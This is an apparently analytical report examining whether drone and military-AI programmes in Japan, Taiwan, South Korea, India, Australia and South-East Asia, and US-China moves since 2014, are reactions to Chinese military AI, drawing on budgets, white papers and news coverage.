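Japan's Ministry of Defense lists its largest drone purchase, 17 MQ-9Bs, among its responses to Chinese aircraft carrier activity in the Pacific. Its 2027 budget request says Chinese carriers entered the Pacific five times in 2025, up from twice in 2022, and that take-offs and landings from them there rose from about 320 to about 1,460. The drones account for nearly four-fifths of the total cost of items priced so far in the request's chapter on uncrewed systems, although that share will fall as the ministry prices other items.

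Japanese officials say they are adopting AI mainly because they believe it now influences who wins battles and because they have too few troops. *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)*, a March 2026 planning paper from Japan's Ministry of Defense, takes its examples of AI in combat from Ukraine. The only Chinese AI product it mentions is DeepSeek, which it lists with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The paper comes closer to blaming Chinese AI when it covers cyber defence, because it discusses Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington links to Beijing, alongside AI-automated attacks.

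The ministry does not list Chinese military AI among its stated reasons for these purchases, which is fairly strong evidence that the PLA's software did not drive them. Governments often avoid naming a powerful neighbour out of tact, but the ministry names China when it discusses carriers, anti-satellite tests and the sixfold growth in Chinese military satellites over twelve years. It also has an incentive to mention any Chinese threat that would help it get money.

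The joint command's system is the part of the request most likely to be a reaction to Chinese AI. Officials do not describe it that way, but their public explanation may be incomplete, because the ministry can publish a count of carrier take-offs while what it knows about Chinese software is probably secret. The ministry also says it wants "superiority" in decision-making, which only makes sense in comparison with an opponent. If Chinese software helps the PLA find and strike targets sooner, Japanese commanders have less time to decide, and a system that speeds up their decisions is an obvious response.

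These papers do not cite North Korea as a reason for drones and AI. North Korea matters more for missile defence. The March paper describes the American alliance as the cornerstone of Japan's cooperation with other countries, but does not use it to justify drones.

News On Japan's *Japan Defense White Paper Highlights AI and Drone Warfare* reports that the 2026 edition of the ministry's yearly white paper calls China's military activities Japan's greatest strategic challenge ever and adds a chapter on AI and drones. The chapter, however, draws its lessons from Ukraine, and ABC News' *Japan says combat drones key to adapting to new warfare* (2026) adds the Middle East. These are separate arguments, so a headline combining China, AI and Japanese rearmament would mislead readers about the cause, even though the white paper covers all three.

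### China's reaction to Japan's plans

On 20 July 2026 the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, gave a full page and four articles to Japan's drones. The newspaper argued that uncrewed weapons let Japan get around its constitution's limits on offensive forces (Albee Zhang, 2026, *China's military mouthpiece issues full-page warning on Japan's drone power*). One article accused Tokyo of seeking "asymmetric advantages on future battlefields" as part of a wider remilitarization.

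The page was part of a longer campaign. In June, China Military's *The expansionist essence of Japan's revision of the 'Three Security Documents'* (2026) had described Japan's new strategy as a redesign of its military capabilities that would affect the regional balance. In September a Chinese news programme, 看看新闻KNEWS's *日本为何迫不及待用AI“武装”自己？* ("Why is Japan so impatient to 'arm' itself with AI?", 2026), treated the humanoid robots as an extension of Japan's military expansion. Fortune (2026) reported that Beijing calls the whole build-up "new militarism".

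This evidence shows that Chinese officials and editors pay attention to Japanese drones, but not that the PLA has bought anything because of them, which the fourth condition requires. Criticism is also a cheaper alternative to arming if it persuades Japanese voters or other Asian governments to oppose the programme. So far it has not stopped the ministry, which asked for more drones six weeks after the PLA Daily page appeared.

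A PLA request for jammers or interceptors to deal with Japanese coastal drones would be better evidence, as would new defences on the ships that would have to pass Japan's south-western islands. The tenders from 2023 and 2024 came too early to show this, because Japan announced SHIELD only in August 2025. The one cyber request that pointed towards Japan concerned old encryption, not drones. The PLA may be reacting in secret, or it may wait until SHIELD exists. It would want defences against cheap drones even if it expected to meet them only off Taiwan, so a large purchase would be hard to attribute to Japan.

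### Heath's forecast after seven years

Heath was right about the direction Japan would take. A joint command that uses AI to combine data and select targets, with satellites sending data to its missiles, would fairly count as a version of "intelligent operations". But Japan has been slow. Seven years after the forecast, the two main systems appear in a budget request without a price, and the projects listed under AI in the current budget cost less than 2% of what Japan is spending on long-range missiles and related equipment.

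The evidence for Heath's explanation is much weaker. Heath expected Japan to adopt these methods to match the PLA, but Japanese officials mostly write about Ukraine and about having too few soldiers. For the joint command, they plan to use existing foreign technology to field a system early, while developing Japanese technology alongside it. They have not named a supplier, though an American one would be the obvious choice for an ally. They say they want to use uncrewed systems better than any other organization in the world, which is a different goal from matching China.

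In the terms of Zhang's 2020 article, this is mainly emulation of Ukraine. A supporter of Heath's forecast could argue, probably correctly, that Japan would be in no hurry to copy Ukraine if China were not its neighbour. The Japanese government brought forward by two years its target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence because it thought its surroundings were becoming more dangerous. But this argument relies on Chinese power in general, and would apply equally if the PLA had no AI.

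Heath also predicted that some countries would buy more weapons to deter the PLA, and Japan has done so as well. The ministry again explains its new missiles by pointing to the ships and landing forces they would hit.

### Taiwan's drones and the fight over paying for them

Taiwan's government wants to buy about 210,000 military drones over six years, or about 35,000 a year. AsiaOne's *Taiwan president pushes $8b military drone bill ahead of crucial vote* (2026) reported that President Lai Ching-te called the purchase a test of Taiwan's resolve to defend itself, while the government said it could not wait, citing wars including the one in Ukraine. At NT$210 billion, the drones would cost an average of NT$1 million (roughly $31,000) each. The purchase covers several kinds of drone, but most must be fairly simple at that price. By comparison, each MQ-9B in Japan's request costs about ¥17 billion,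 or more than $100 million.

The drones were originally part of a special defence budget that the cabinet proposed, worth NT$1.25 trillion (about $39 billion) over eight years. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*, reports that the opposition-controlled legislature approved a version capped at NT$780 billion, 38 per cent less than proposed. The original package was also meant to support T-Dome, a layered air-defence network that Lai announced in October 2025. The threat of Chinese missiles and aircraft is reason enough to build such a network, whether or not they use AI.

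The opposition's version of the defense bill cut money for drones. *Taiwan to draft new drone budget after defense bill cuts* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the cabinet decided to write a separate drone bill, citing national security and the need for a domestic supply chain. *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) puts that bill at NT$210 billion.

The legislature rejected the cabinet's bill in August and adopted the opposition's, which was more generous on paper. According to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026), it allows NT$240 billion in principle, and more if the legislature agrees. But a spending cap does not guarantee any purchases, and Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo*, considered the programme's future uncertain.

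The dispute between Taiwan's cabinet and legislature makes it hard to say how strongly Taiwan is reacting. The cabinet's proposals suggest alarm, while what the legislature approved suggests hesitation. Neither side's case depended on Chinese AI. A cheap drone that can hit a landing craft is useful against an invasion fleet whether or not the fleet has advanced software.

### Why Taiwan is slow to adopt AI

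Taiwan makes the world's most advanced computer chips, but its armed forces are only beginning to use AI. This is the main finding of *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026). Chao and Bresnick reviewed every Mandarin article on AI that Taiwan's military journals and the think tank linked to its defence ministry had openly published since 2023. Of the nearly 50 articles, about a third dealt with Taiwan's own problems in adopting AI. The same publications carried nearly 90 articles on uncrewed systems.

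The articles describe obstacles in six areas: governance, digital infrastructure, data, cybersecurity, cooperation with civilian firms, and talent. On governance, they criticise the ministry for having neither a unified framework for AI nor common technical standards. Each service could therefore build systems to its own specifications and pay for the same work twice. The criticism is mainly about waste, but incompatible systems would be a worse problem, because a navy program that cannot read the air force's data would be of little use in a joint defence.

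Since 2024 the ministry has set up a Defense Innovation Office and a separate AI office, which focuses on applications such as image recognition and cyber defence. It has also encouraged the services to adopt AI tools and plans a committee to classify risks and check new systems. Chao and Bresnick regard these as real steps from a ministry that has often failed to carry out its reforms, but they want the AI office to set rules and priorities for the whole force instead of focusing on adoption.

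Taiwan may be moving slowly because its leaders do not see Chinese AI as an urgent threat, or because they want to respond but cannot. Richardson's model allows for both explanations, since a weak reaction and a heavy cost burden can produce the same slow growth.

The evidence on drones suggests that the government is trying to react but has been blocked. The cabinet asked for a large programme, lost much of the money and tried again within months. Suppliers are probably a second obstacle, since a government that insists on drones made at home has to wait for local firms to expand. A shortage of factories is therefore not evidence of how threatened the government feels.

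Politics explains less about AI. The legislature controls the money, but the ministry can write technical standards and make its services store data in the same format without a vote. Its failure to do so points to weak organization, low priority or both. The publication counts suggest that AI gets less attention than drones, but they are a rough measure because Taiwan's defence community is small and much of its work is secret.

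Weak organization does not imply a weak sense of threat either. Bresnick found in his earlier study of Chinese military writing that PLA authors also complained about poor data and missing standards, and nobody concludes from this that the PLA is uninterested in AI. Armed forces may have these problems however much they want the technology.

A third explanation is that Taiwan is responding sensibly to China with something other than AI. Smith's work on arms races shows why a weaker country might choose a different technology from its stronger rival. Drones, mines and mobile missiles can sink landing ships now, while a targeting system without good data might take years to become reliable. On this view, Taiwan is adopting AI slowly partly because it has chosen to buy other weapons first. Chao and Bresnick would probably answer that this is risky, because Taiwan may be the first to face the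 PLA's new systems and would need to share data quickly with American forces.

More money would help to separate these explanations. If the legislature funded military AI generously and adoption sped up, that would show that politics had been the obstacle. If the money went unspent, or the services bought incompatible systems, the problem would be in the ministry. If the ministry had the money and the authority but still put drones first, it would be hard to argue that it was buying weapons because it feared Chinese AI.

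### How the two cases meet the four conditions

| Condition | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| The build-up is abnormally fast | Met for uncrewed systems; unknown for AI, which has no clear baseline | Met for total spending in 2025 alone; unmet so far for AI |
| It responds to China | Met, together with other causes | Met |
| It responds to Chinese AI in particular | Unmet for most drones; unknown for decision support | Unmet for most drones; unknown for AI |
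| China responds in turn | Unknown; criticism but no known purchases | Unknown |

The first row supports the claim more than it may appear to, because Japan's uncrewed systems grew from a small base and still account for only about 3 per cent of new defence contracts. The fourth condition is especially hard to test in Taiwan's case. The PLA has prepared for a war over the island for decades, so a new Chinese weapon aimed at Taiwan may not be a response to anything Taiwan has bought.

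The verdict on Japan under the third condition could change within weeks. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is revising the country's national security strategy, defence strategy and build-up programme. The target date is 18 December, according to *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件” 分析人士：严重威胁地区和平稳定* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻. Brookings' *Japan's national security* attributes the early revision to the steady worsening of Japan's security environment since 2022. According to the Kyodo report, the government plans for the full use of AI to be one of the main pillars of Japan's defence.

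Other parts of the revision have little to do with AI. *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026) reports an emphasis on denial, the ability to stop an attack from succeeding rather than punish the attacker afterwards. The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy, analysts warn* (2026) describes a plan to depend less on China for minerals, energy and food. If the final texts cite the PLA's AI as a reason for Japan's own, they will be the first clear official support for Heath's explanation. The amounts the ministry then budgets for the joint command's system and the AI satellite will show how important that reason is to it.

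## South Korea, India, Australia and South-East Asia as comparison cases

Japan and Taiwan both worry mainly about China, so their programmes can't show how fast a similar country would adopt drones and AI if it worried less about China. Other countries in the region allow a rough comparison. South Korea prepares mainly for war with North Korea. India has hostile borders with both Pakistan and China, while Australia plans mainly against China but is thousands of kilometres away. In South-East Asia, Chinese forces have rammed and boarded a Philippine navy boat, yet Indonesia has bought Chinese drones. If Chinese AI were the reason for the region's programmes, the countries most exposed to China should be making the greatest effort, and they should have sped up after Chinese advances.

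### South Korea

On 26 June 2026 South Korea's defence ministry announced that it would train all of the country's roughly 500,000 military personnel to fly drones. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* that the ministry wants roughly one training drone per squad by 2029, or about 60,000 in all, with about 11,000 arriving in 2026. It had first said 110,000, as ChinaTechNews noted, and then corrected itself. It also wants more than 20,000 cheap expendable drones, including loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. The plan uses AI mainly for drone swarms.

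AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) reports that Ahn Gyu-back, the defence minister, warned of North Korea's progress with uncrewed systems and said that large numbers of cheap drones were changing warfare. Officials did not give the PLA as a reason for the training. Five North Korean drones had crossed the border in December 2022, and Seoul set up a central drone command the following year.

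The new plan takes combat units away from that command and gives them to the army, navy, air force and marines. Officials told Bahk that the change follows Ukraine's example, where drones gradually moved from dedicated units into ordinary brigades and battalions. Domestic politics also played a part. In June a court sentenced the former president, Yoon Suk-yeol, to 30 years in prison over a drone incursion into North Korea. Prosecutors said he had meant to use the incursion to justify martial law.

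South Korea also has a shrinking pool of conscripts. Young men must serve, so the size of each age group largely determines the size of the army, and the number of 20-year-old men fell by about 30 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Since 2023 the ministry's main reform plan has aimed for manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed vehicles and aircraft work with uncrewed ones, partly so that fewer soldiers can do the same job.

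Ahn promised that the drone plan would use only South Korean components because of security concerns about Chinese ones. This is a response to China, but it would make equal sense if the PLA had no AI. One of the planned weapons, K-LUCAS, is meant to deter North Korea. It is a Korean version of an American attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed.

### Why Seoul moved faster than Tokyo

In February 2026 the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore held a workshop on Chinese AI and regional security. The workshop report, *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026), summarises a talk by Brian Waidelich, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States, on why South Korea appears to have adopted military AI faster than Japan. Waidelich considered the two countries similar in their security problems, ageing populations and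 doubts about the American alliance, so he looked for the explanation in how they make decisions.

South Korea's defence system is more centralised than Japan's, with authority running from the president through the ministry to the armed forces. South Korea also tries new equipment in demonstration units before buying it for the whole force, and sets firmer targets for people and capabilities. Japan has concentrated more on teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In the discussion, Waidelich accepted that culture probably also matters, including Japanese caution about military technology and memories of militarism.

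If Chinese AI determined how fast its neighbours adopted military AI, Japan should be ahead of South Korea, because China worries Tokyo much more than it worries Seoul. South Korea's lead is therefore weak evidence against the 2019 warning. The workshop report gives no measure of how large that lead is. Waidelich's premise that the two countries face similar threats is also doubtful, since Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery and Tokyo is not. A closer enemy could explain South Korea's speed just as well as a more centralised ministry could, and neither explanation involves the PLA.

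Mae Chow and Miguel Alberto Gomez, of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, came closer to supporting the warning. They argued that advances in Chinese military AI are making Chinese policy circles more confident and making the United States and its allies feel more threatened. This is how a security dilemma would begin, but a government that feels threatened may not buy more weapons. Chow and Gomez also cautioned that the effect of AI depends on training and how widely a force adopts it.

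The workshop report nevertheless concludes that AI can strengthen armed forces without necessarily destabilising deterrence. For instance, AI can improve early warning, which makes surprise attacks harder. Daniel Balazs, a researcher at the school, suggested studying the Chinese argument that China's military AI might make the region more stable by preventing American dominance. Both ideas are plausible, but the workshop did not test them. Even if deterrence holds, China's neighbours may still arm, just as the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of missiles while deterring each other for decades during the Cold War.

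### India

India appointed a task force on military AI in February 2018, a few months after Xi called for an "intelligent military". The chairman of Tata Sons, a large industrial group, led it. ELP's *Alerts & Updates 13th Feb 2019* (2019), a law firm's bulletin, describes the resulting plan for a Defence AI Project Agency. The Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), a government release, states that the defence minister chairs a council above the agency. The timing suggests that India could have been reacting to China, but many other governments wrote AI strategies in the same period.

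India budgeted little for military AI. An order by its Department of Defence Production gave the agency 1 billion rupees a year for five years and required each of the three services to set aside the same amount. The total was 4 billion rupees a year, about $55 million at the time, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the defence budget. The government would probably have spent more if Chinese AI had alarmed it.

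The projects have since become more ambitious. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) reported that the Indian AI company Sarvam and other start-ups were negotiating with the ministry in April over a defence AI centre worth 3 billion rupees (about $31 million). The article connects the plan to a dispute between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic over the use of AI in war, and says India wants to avoid depending on foreign AI. In October, Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) reported a framework under which Sarvam will develop applications for operations, training and decision support. This concern about suppliers would give India a reason to build its own models even if it were on good terms with China.

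Drones get far more money. Free Press Journal's *India To Place $2 Billion Military Drone Order* reports that India may order more than 200 billion rupees' worth of tactical drones from domestic firms this year, nearly seven times the value of recent orders. Spread over about two years of deliveries, that would be a little over 1 per cent of each year's defence budget. The order estimate comes from Drone Federation India, a trade body whose members would receive the orders, so it may be optimistic.

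The increase followed the conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, when both countries used drones at scale for the first time. In July 2025 India's army chief announced drone platoons called Ashni, and IANS's *Indian Army raises 'drone warriors' in a year* reports that infantry units had them by May 2026. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that 385 battalions have them. In 2026 the government approved another $5.46 billion of equipment, including kamikaze drones, missiles and electronic warfare systems, according to The Express Tribune's *India approves buying $5.46 billion in military equipment* (2026).

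India's effort is partly a response to China. After a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian soldiers in June 2020, India leased two American patrol drones and ordered others from Israeli and Indian firms. In October 2024 it agreed to buy 31 American MQ-9Bs, partly to watch the Chinese border and Chinese ships in the Indian Ocean. The deal was worth about $3.5 billion, more than the expected domestic orders. *MoD Seeks 2,715 Logistic Drones for Indian Army Border Operations* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the defence ministry is also seeking 2,715 supply drones for high-altitude border areas. But the supply drones are needed because mountain roads are bad, and the patrol drones would have ships to watch even without AI.

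Pakistan could in principle bring Chinese AI to India's western border, because it buys many of its weapons from China. However, the drones that DW names in its account of the 2025 fighting were Turkish. India's air force is also short of combat squadrons, and Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that drones could partly make up for the shortage.

### Australia

Australia is the clearest case outside Japan and Taiwan of a country that builds uncrewed weapons with China in mind. In September 2025 it committed A$1.7 billion over five years to the Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine from the Australian arm of the American company Anduril. That December it committed about A$1.4 billion to the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia to fly with crewed fighters. In a trial the same week, a Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. The Ghost Shark is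 a better example of military AI than a quadcopter steered by a soldier, because it has to make many decisions by itself under water.

In its 2024 defence strategy, the Australian government accuses China of coercive tactics in territorial disputes, and Chinese ships have since come much closer to Australia. In February 2025, a Chinese cruiser, a frigate and a supply ship held live-fire drills in the Tasman Sea with little warning, forcing dozens of airliners to divert, and then sailed around Australia (Lin, Hart and colleagues, *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, 2026).

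The Ghost Bat programme is too old to be a reaction to any of this, or to recent Chinese AI. Boeing unveiled the aircraft in February 2019 and first flew it two years later. The FH-97, an early Chinese design of the same type, did not appear until the Zhuhai air show in September 2021. The idea of the uncrewed wingman came largely from American research, which Australia and China both followed.

Uncrewed systems are also a small part of what Australia is buying to counter China. The Ghost Shark costs about A$340 million a year. The nuclear-powered submarines planned under the AUKUS agreement with Britain and the United States will cost A$268 billion to A$368 billion by the mid-2050s, an average of more than A$8 billion a year even at the low end. Australia hopes to export both the Ghost Bat and the Ghost Shark, so it has an industrial as well as a military reason to build them.

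### South-East Asia

The Philippines faces the most Chinese pressure in South-East Asia. Lin and colleagues found that China's coast guard more than doubled its presence around Scarborough Shoal in 2025, and the Philippine navy counted 286 Chinese military vessels that year in waters Manila claims. The country's best-known purchase against China is the BrahMos anti-ship missile, which it ordered from India in 2022 for about $375 million. Much of its uncrewed equipment came from the United States, including small boats for watching disputed waters. The Philippines is clearly responding to China, but its response involves little AI. It has less money than Japan or Australia, and anti-ship missiles are an obvious purchase because the pressure it faces comes mainly from ships.

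Viet Nam also disputes islands with China. In February 2025, China announced a live-fire exercise in the Gulf of Tonkin on the same day that Hanoi announced a new baseline for its territorial waters there. Viet Nam has bought some American surveillance drones, and Viettel, an army-owned telecommunications company, makes its own. But Hanoi publishes little about its military AI, so outsiders can't tell how much it is doing. It also hedges, trying to stay on workable terms with both China and the United States.

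Singapore has no territorial dispute with China, but it was among the first countries in the region to reorganise for digital warfare, creating a separate Digital and Intelligence Service in 2022. Its navy began patrolling the Singapore Strait with uncrewed boats in 2025. Officials have long warned that the number of conscripts will fall by about a third by 2030. That decline is enough reason for a country with Singapore's wealth and engineering skill to automate.

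Indonesia and China disagree over fishing and energy rights near the Natuna Islands, but Indonesia took delivery of Chinese CH-4 attack drones in 2019. In 2023 it ordered 12 Turkish Anka drones for $300 million. A government that bought drones because it feared China's would be unlikely to choose a Chinese supplier, which would know their weaknesses and could withhold spare parts. Indonesia seems to want the capability itself, and several suppliers are keen to sell it.

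### Does effort follow exposure?

The table ranks the seven countries by how much Chinese military pressure they face. Both the ranking and the judgements of effort are only approximate, because governments publish different information and count drones differently.

| Country | Exposure to China | Known effort in AI and uncrewed systems | What preceded the main programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | High | Small, with American help | Chinese pressure at sea |
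| India | High on the land border | Large in drones, small in AI | Galwan in 2020; conflict with Pakistan in 2025 |
| Viet Nam | Fairly high | Small as far as is public | No single event |
| Australia | Moderate, but the main concern | Large for its forces | American research; worry about China |
| Indonesia | Moderate to low | Moderate, mostly imported drones | Offers from foreign suppliers |
| South Korea | Lower than from North Korea | Large | North Korean drones in 2022; Ukraine |
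| Singapore | Low | Moderate to large | Falling number of conscripts |

Effort does not rise with exposure. The Philippines and Viet Nam are near the top of the list but do little, while South Korea and Singapore are at the bottom and do a lot. Wealth explains some of this, so it is fairer to compare countries with similar incomes. Among the richer countries, South Korea seems to have moved faster than Japan, although Japan is more exposed. Among the poorer countries, Indonesia has bought more large attack drones than the Philippines, which is under much greater pressure. Australia fits the prediction best, because it is building advanced uncrewed weapons even though it has no hostile neighbour.

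The timing is also weak evidence of a reaction to China. None of the programmes above clearly began or sped up because of the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 or the parade in September 2025. India expanded its programmes after fighting Pakistan, and South Korea created its drone command after North Korean drones crossed the border. India's AI task force, started in 2018, most closely matches the timing of a Chinese announcement, but little funding followed.

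Seven countries are too few for a statistical test, and reactions to North Korea and Pakistan may hide a smaller reaction to China. Countries most exposed to the PLA's software are also most exposed to its ships, so even a strong link with exposure would show only that they were responding to China, not to Chinese AI in particular. The comparison does show that an Asian country can adopt drones and AI quickly without much fear of China.

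### Ukraine as a common cause

The war in Ukraine explains the recent growth in cheap drones much better. Officials in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all cite it, and Indian newspapers list it among the causes of India's purchases. China is studying the same war, so the war could be driving the growth on both sides.

In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) traced how fast the lessons reach the PLA. According to the South China Morning Post, they read more than 90 Chinese-language items from 45 publications, dated July 2022 to August 2026. For five innovations, including uncrewed attack boats and drones guided through fibre-optic cable, they noted when each first appeared in combat, when Chinese analysts first wrote about it, and when the PLA first openly trained with it or showed equipment for it. The analysts usually described a new technique within four months, but the PLA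 usually needed a year or more to change its training, equipment or organisation.

The fastest case followed Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine hit bomber bases with drones launched from inside Russia on 1 June 2025. Four and a half months later, a PLA brigade practised defending against a drone attack in an exercise involving more than 20 drone operators. Chinese state television's report on the exercise did not mention Ukraine, so the connection is Lee and Bondar's inference. The Chinese navy took longer, first training against uncrewed boats in August 2025, 35 months after a Ukrainian sea drone washed ashore near Sevastopol.

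In April 2026 frigates of the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, which would fight any war over Taiwan, held a live-fire exercise against uncrewed boats. Japan had announced its SHIELD coastal defence plan eight months earlier, and Taiwan has been developing sea drones. Ukraine's attacks on Russian ships are enough to explain the exercise, though the PLA could also have had Japan and Taiwan in mind. The navy's training began in the same month that Japan announced its plan, too soon to be a response to it. Many of the Chinese authors studied the war in Ukraine as designers of harbour and air defences, and they treated the Ukrainian strikes as a preview of attacks on China.

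South Korea and China have drawn a similar conclusion about command. Seoul is following Ukraine's example by handing its drones to lower-level units. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that in November 2026 writers in the PLA's newspaper complained that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. They cited Delta, the Ukrainian system that gives frontline units a shared picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. If it did, South Korea and China would have made similar reforms without either copying the other.

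Russia is a second source of lessons for China. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying The Telegraph, reports that Russia shared its experience with Chinese troops at exercises in Russia this autumn, where it says it used more than 500 drones. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan learn more from Ukraine's side of the war.

The war in Ukraine can't explain the Ghost Bat or India's AI agency, both of which date from before the full-scale invasion of 2022. It also doesn't explain why countries that watched the same war bought such different amounts, which depends on money, industry and how threatened they feel. Countries may also draw different lessons from the war. According to Bloj's *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine* (2026), the PLA regards it as a "transitional phase" before the large-scale use of AI and drone swarms. If China fields such swarms and its neighbours then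 add AI to their own cheap drones to keep up, they will be reacting to China, as Heath and Gill predicted, and not only to the war in Ukraine.

### Allies, exporters and cheaper drones

The United States is pressing several of these countries to spend more on defence. In 2025 Washington asked Australia to raise its defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP, and South Korea announced that it would reach the same level. These targets cover total budgets, so an ally can meet them by buying frigates instead of military AI. The Washington Examiner's *The drone war in Ukraine is a warning the Indo-Pacific cannot ignore* urges allies to study drones in particular, but it is an opinion article, not a government demand. China is partly behind the American pressure, since Washington wants stronger allies mainly because of the PLA. Seoul could therefore end up arming because of China without naming it,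 though Chinese AI would be only a small part of the reason.

The prospect of exports gives governments a reason to buy drones that is unrelated to any enemy. A large home order lets a factory lower its costs and shows foreign customers that the product works. Ahn said South Korea's policy was meant to support the domestic drone industry as well as defence, and India's Press Information Bureau lists higher arms exports among the aims of its defence reforms. India has more than 600 firms making drones and components, which will want orders whatever the PLA does.

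CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict* points out that air power used to belong to countries that could afford expensive aircraft and pilots, and that small drones have greatly lowered the barrier. In Richardson's model, the same fall in the burden of cost that doubled two rivals' budgets would raise the budget of a country that ignores its rivals by only 14 per cent. Cheap drones are therefore enough to explain some growth in military budgets everywhere, but they would produce far more growth among governments already responding to each other's arsenals.

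## How the United States and China respond to each other

The fourth condition, a Chinese response, was the hardest to test in the cases of Japan and Taiwan, because the PLA prepares above all for a war with American forces. A Chinese response to the United States should be easier to find, because both governments publish dated plans and American officials usually give their reasons. The table lists the main moves since 2014 and what each seems mainly to have been a response to.

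| Date | Move | What it mainly answered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | American Third Offset strategy | Chinese and Russian missiles |
| April 2017 | American Project Maven | More drone video than analysts could watch |
| July and October 2017 | China's AI plan; Xi's call for an "intelligent" military | American strategy, commercial AI and economic goals |
| February 2019 | First Pentagon AI strategy | Chinese and Russian investment in AI |
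| March 2021 | Final report of the US commission on AI | China's AI plan |
| August 2023 | American Replicator programme | China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops |
| June 2025 | Fiscal 2026 request, with a separate sum for autonomy | China, among other threats |
| January 2026 | New Pentagon AI strategy | Commercial AI; unnamed adversaries |
| March 2026 | China's new Five-Year Plan | Long-term modernization; American export controls |
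| April 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | China, cheap drones and threats to the US homeland |

### From the Third Offset to the commission on AI

Chuck Hagel, then US defence secretary, launched what became the Third Offset strategy in November 2014. The United States had twice before used technology to offset a rival's strength, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with stealth and precision weapons from the 1970s. This time it would rely largely on autonomy and on people working with machines. Hagel worried that China and Russia were eroding the American lead, especially with long-range missiles that could hit ships and bases. The first big American push for military AI was therefore partly a response to China's growing military power rather than to its progress in AI.

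Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. His memo also mentioned increasingly capable adversaries, but the first users needed help with video from Iraq and Syria. The software that grew out of Maven is now part of American preparations for a much larger war, but that use is a poor guide to why the programme began.

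In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and in October Xi called for an "intelligent" military. The plan was mainly economic. But PLA strategists were responding to the Third Offset, an American military strategy they had been studying closely, as Elsa Kania reported that year. They were also responding to AlphaGo, a Google company's commercial program with no military purpose, which they had seen beat the world's best players of the board game Go.

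The United States then responded to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), the Pentagon launched its first AI strategy on 12 February 2019, a day after a White House order on AI. The strategy's public summary singled out Chinese and Russian investment in military AI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, an average of 31 per cent a year.

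The best evidence that each country reacted to the other comes from these years. Chinese missiles prompted an American strategy that helped interest the PLA in AI, and China's AI plan then alarmed Washington. But most of these moves were plans and reports. Even $1.8 billion was only about 0.2 per cent of the Pentagon's 2024 budget, though Scharre used a higher estimate for 2020.

### Replicator and Chinese numbers

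The most explicit American response to China came in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said the aim was to overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass, meaning its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. The United States would have had the same reason to start Replicator even if the PLA had no AI.

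Replicator's drones were meant to be "attritable", or cheap enough to lose. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) notes that they were intended particularly for the Pacific. DroneXL (2026) reports that the programme struggled to meet its targets and that the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025. It is now part of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Anyone who judged the speed of American arming by the 2023 announcement would have overestimated it, and Chinese planners could have done the same.

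There is no public sign that the PLA bought anything because of Replicator. Its 2023 and 2024 tenders for submarine-detection software seem aimed at American forces, but the United States had led in undersea warfare for decades before Replicator began.

### The American budgets for 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomy its own total, $13.4 billion. In the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, an official said the overall budget would provide what the department needed "for the China fight". Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels and $734 million for underwater systems, among other items. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows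 how scattered the money was. With no earlier published total to compare, it is unclear how fast the Pentagon's overall spending on autonomy grew, but the Navy requested $5.3 billion for autonomy, $2.2 billion more than the year before.

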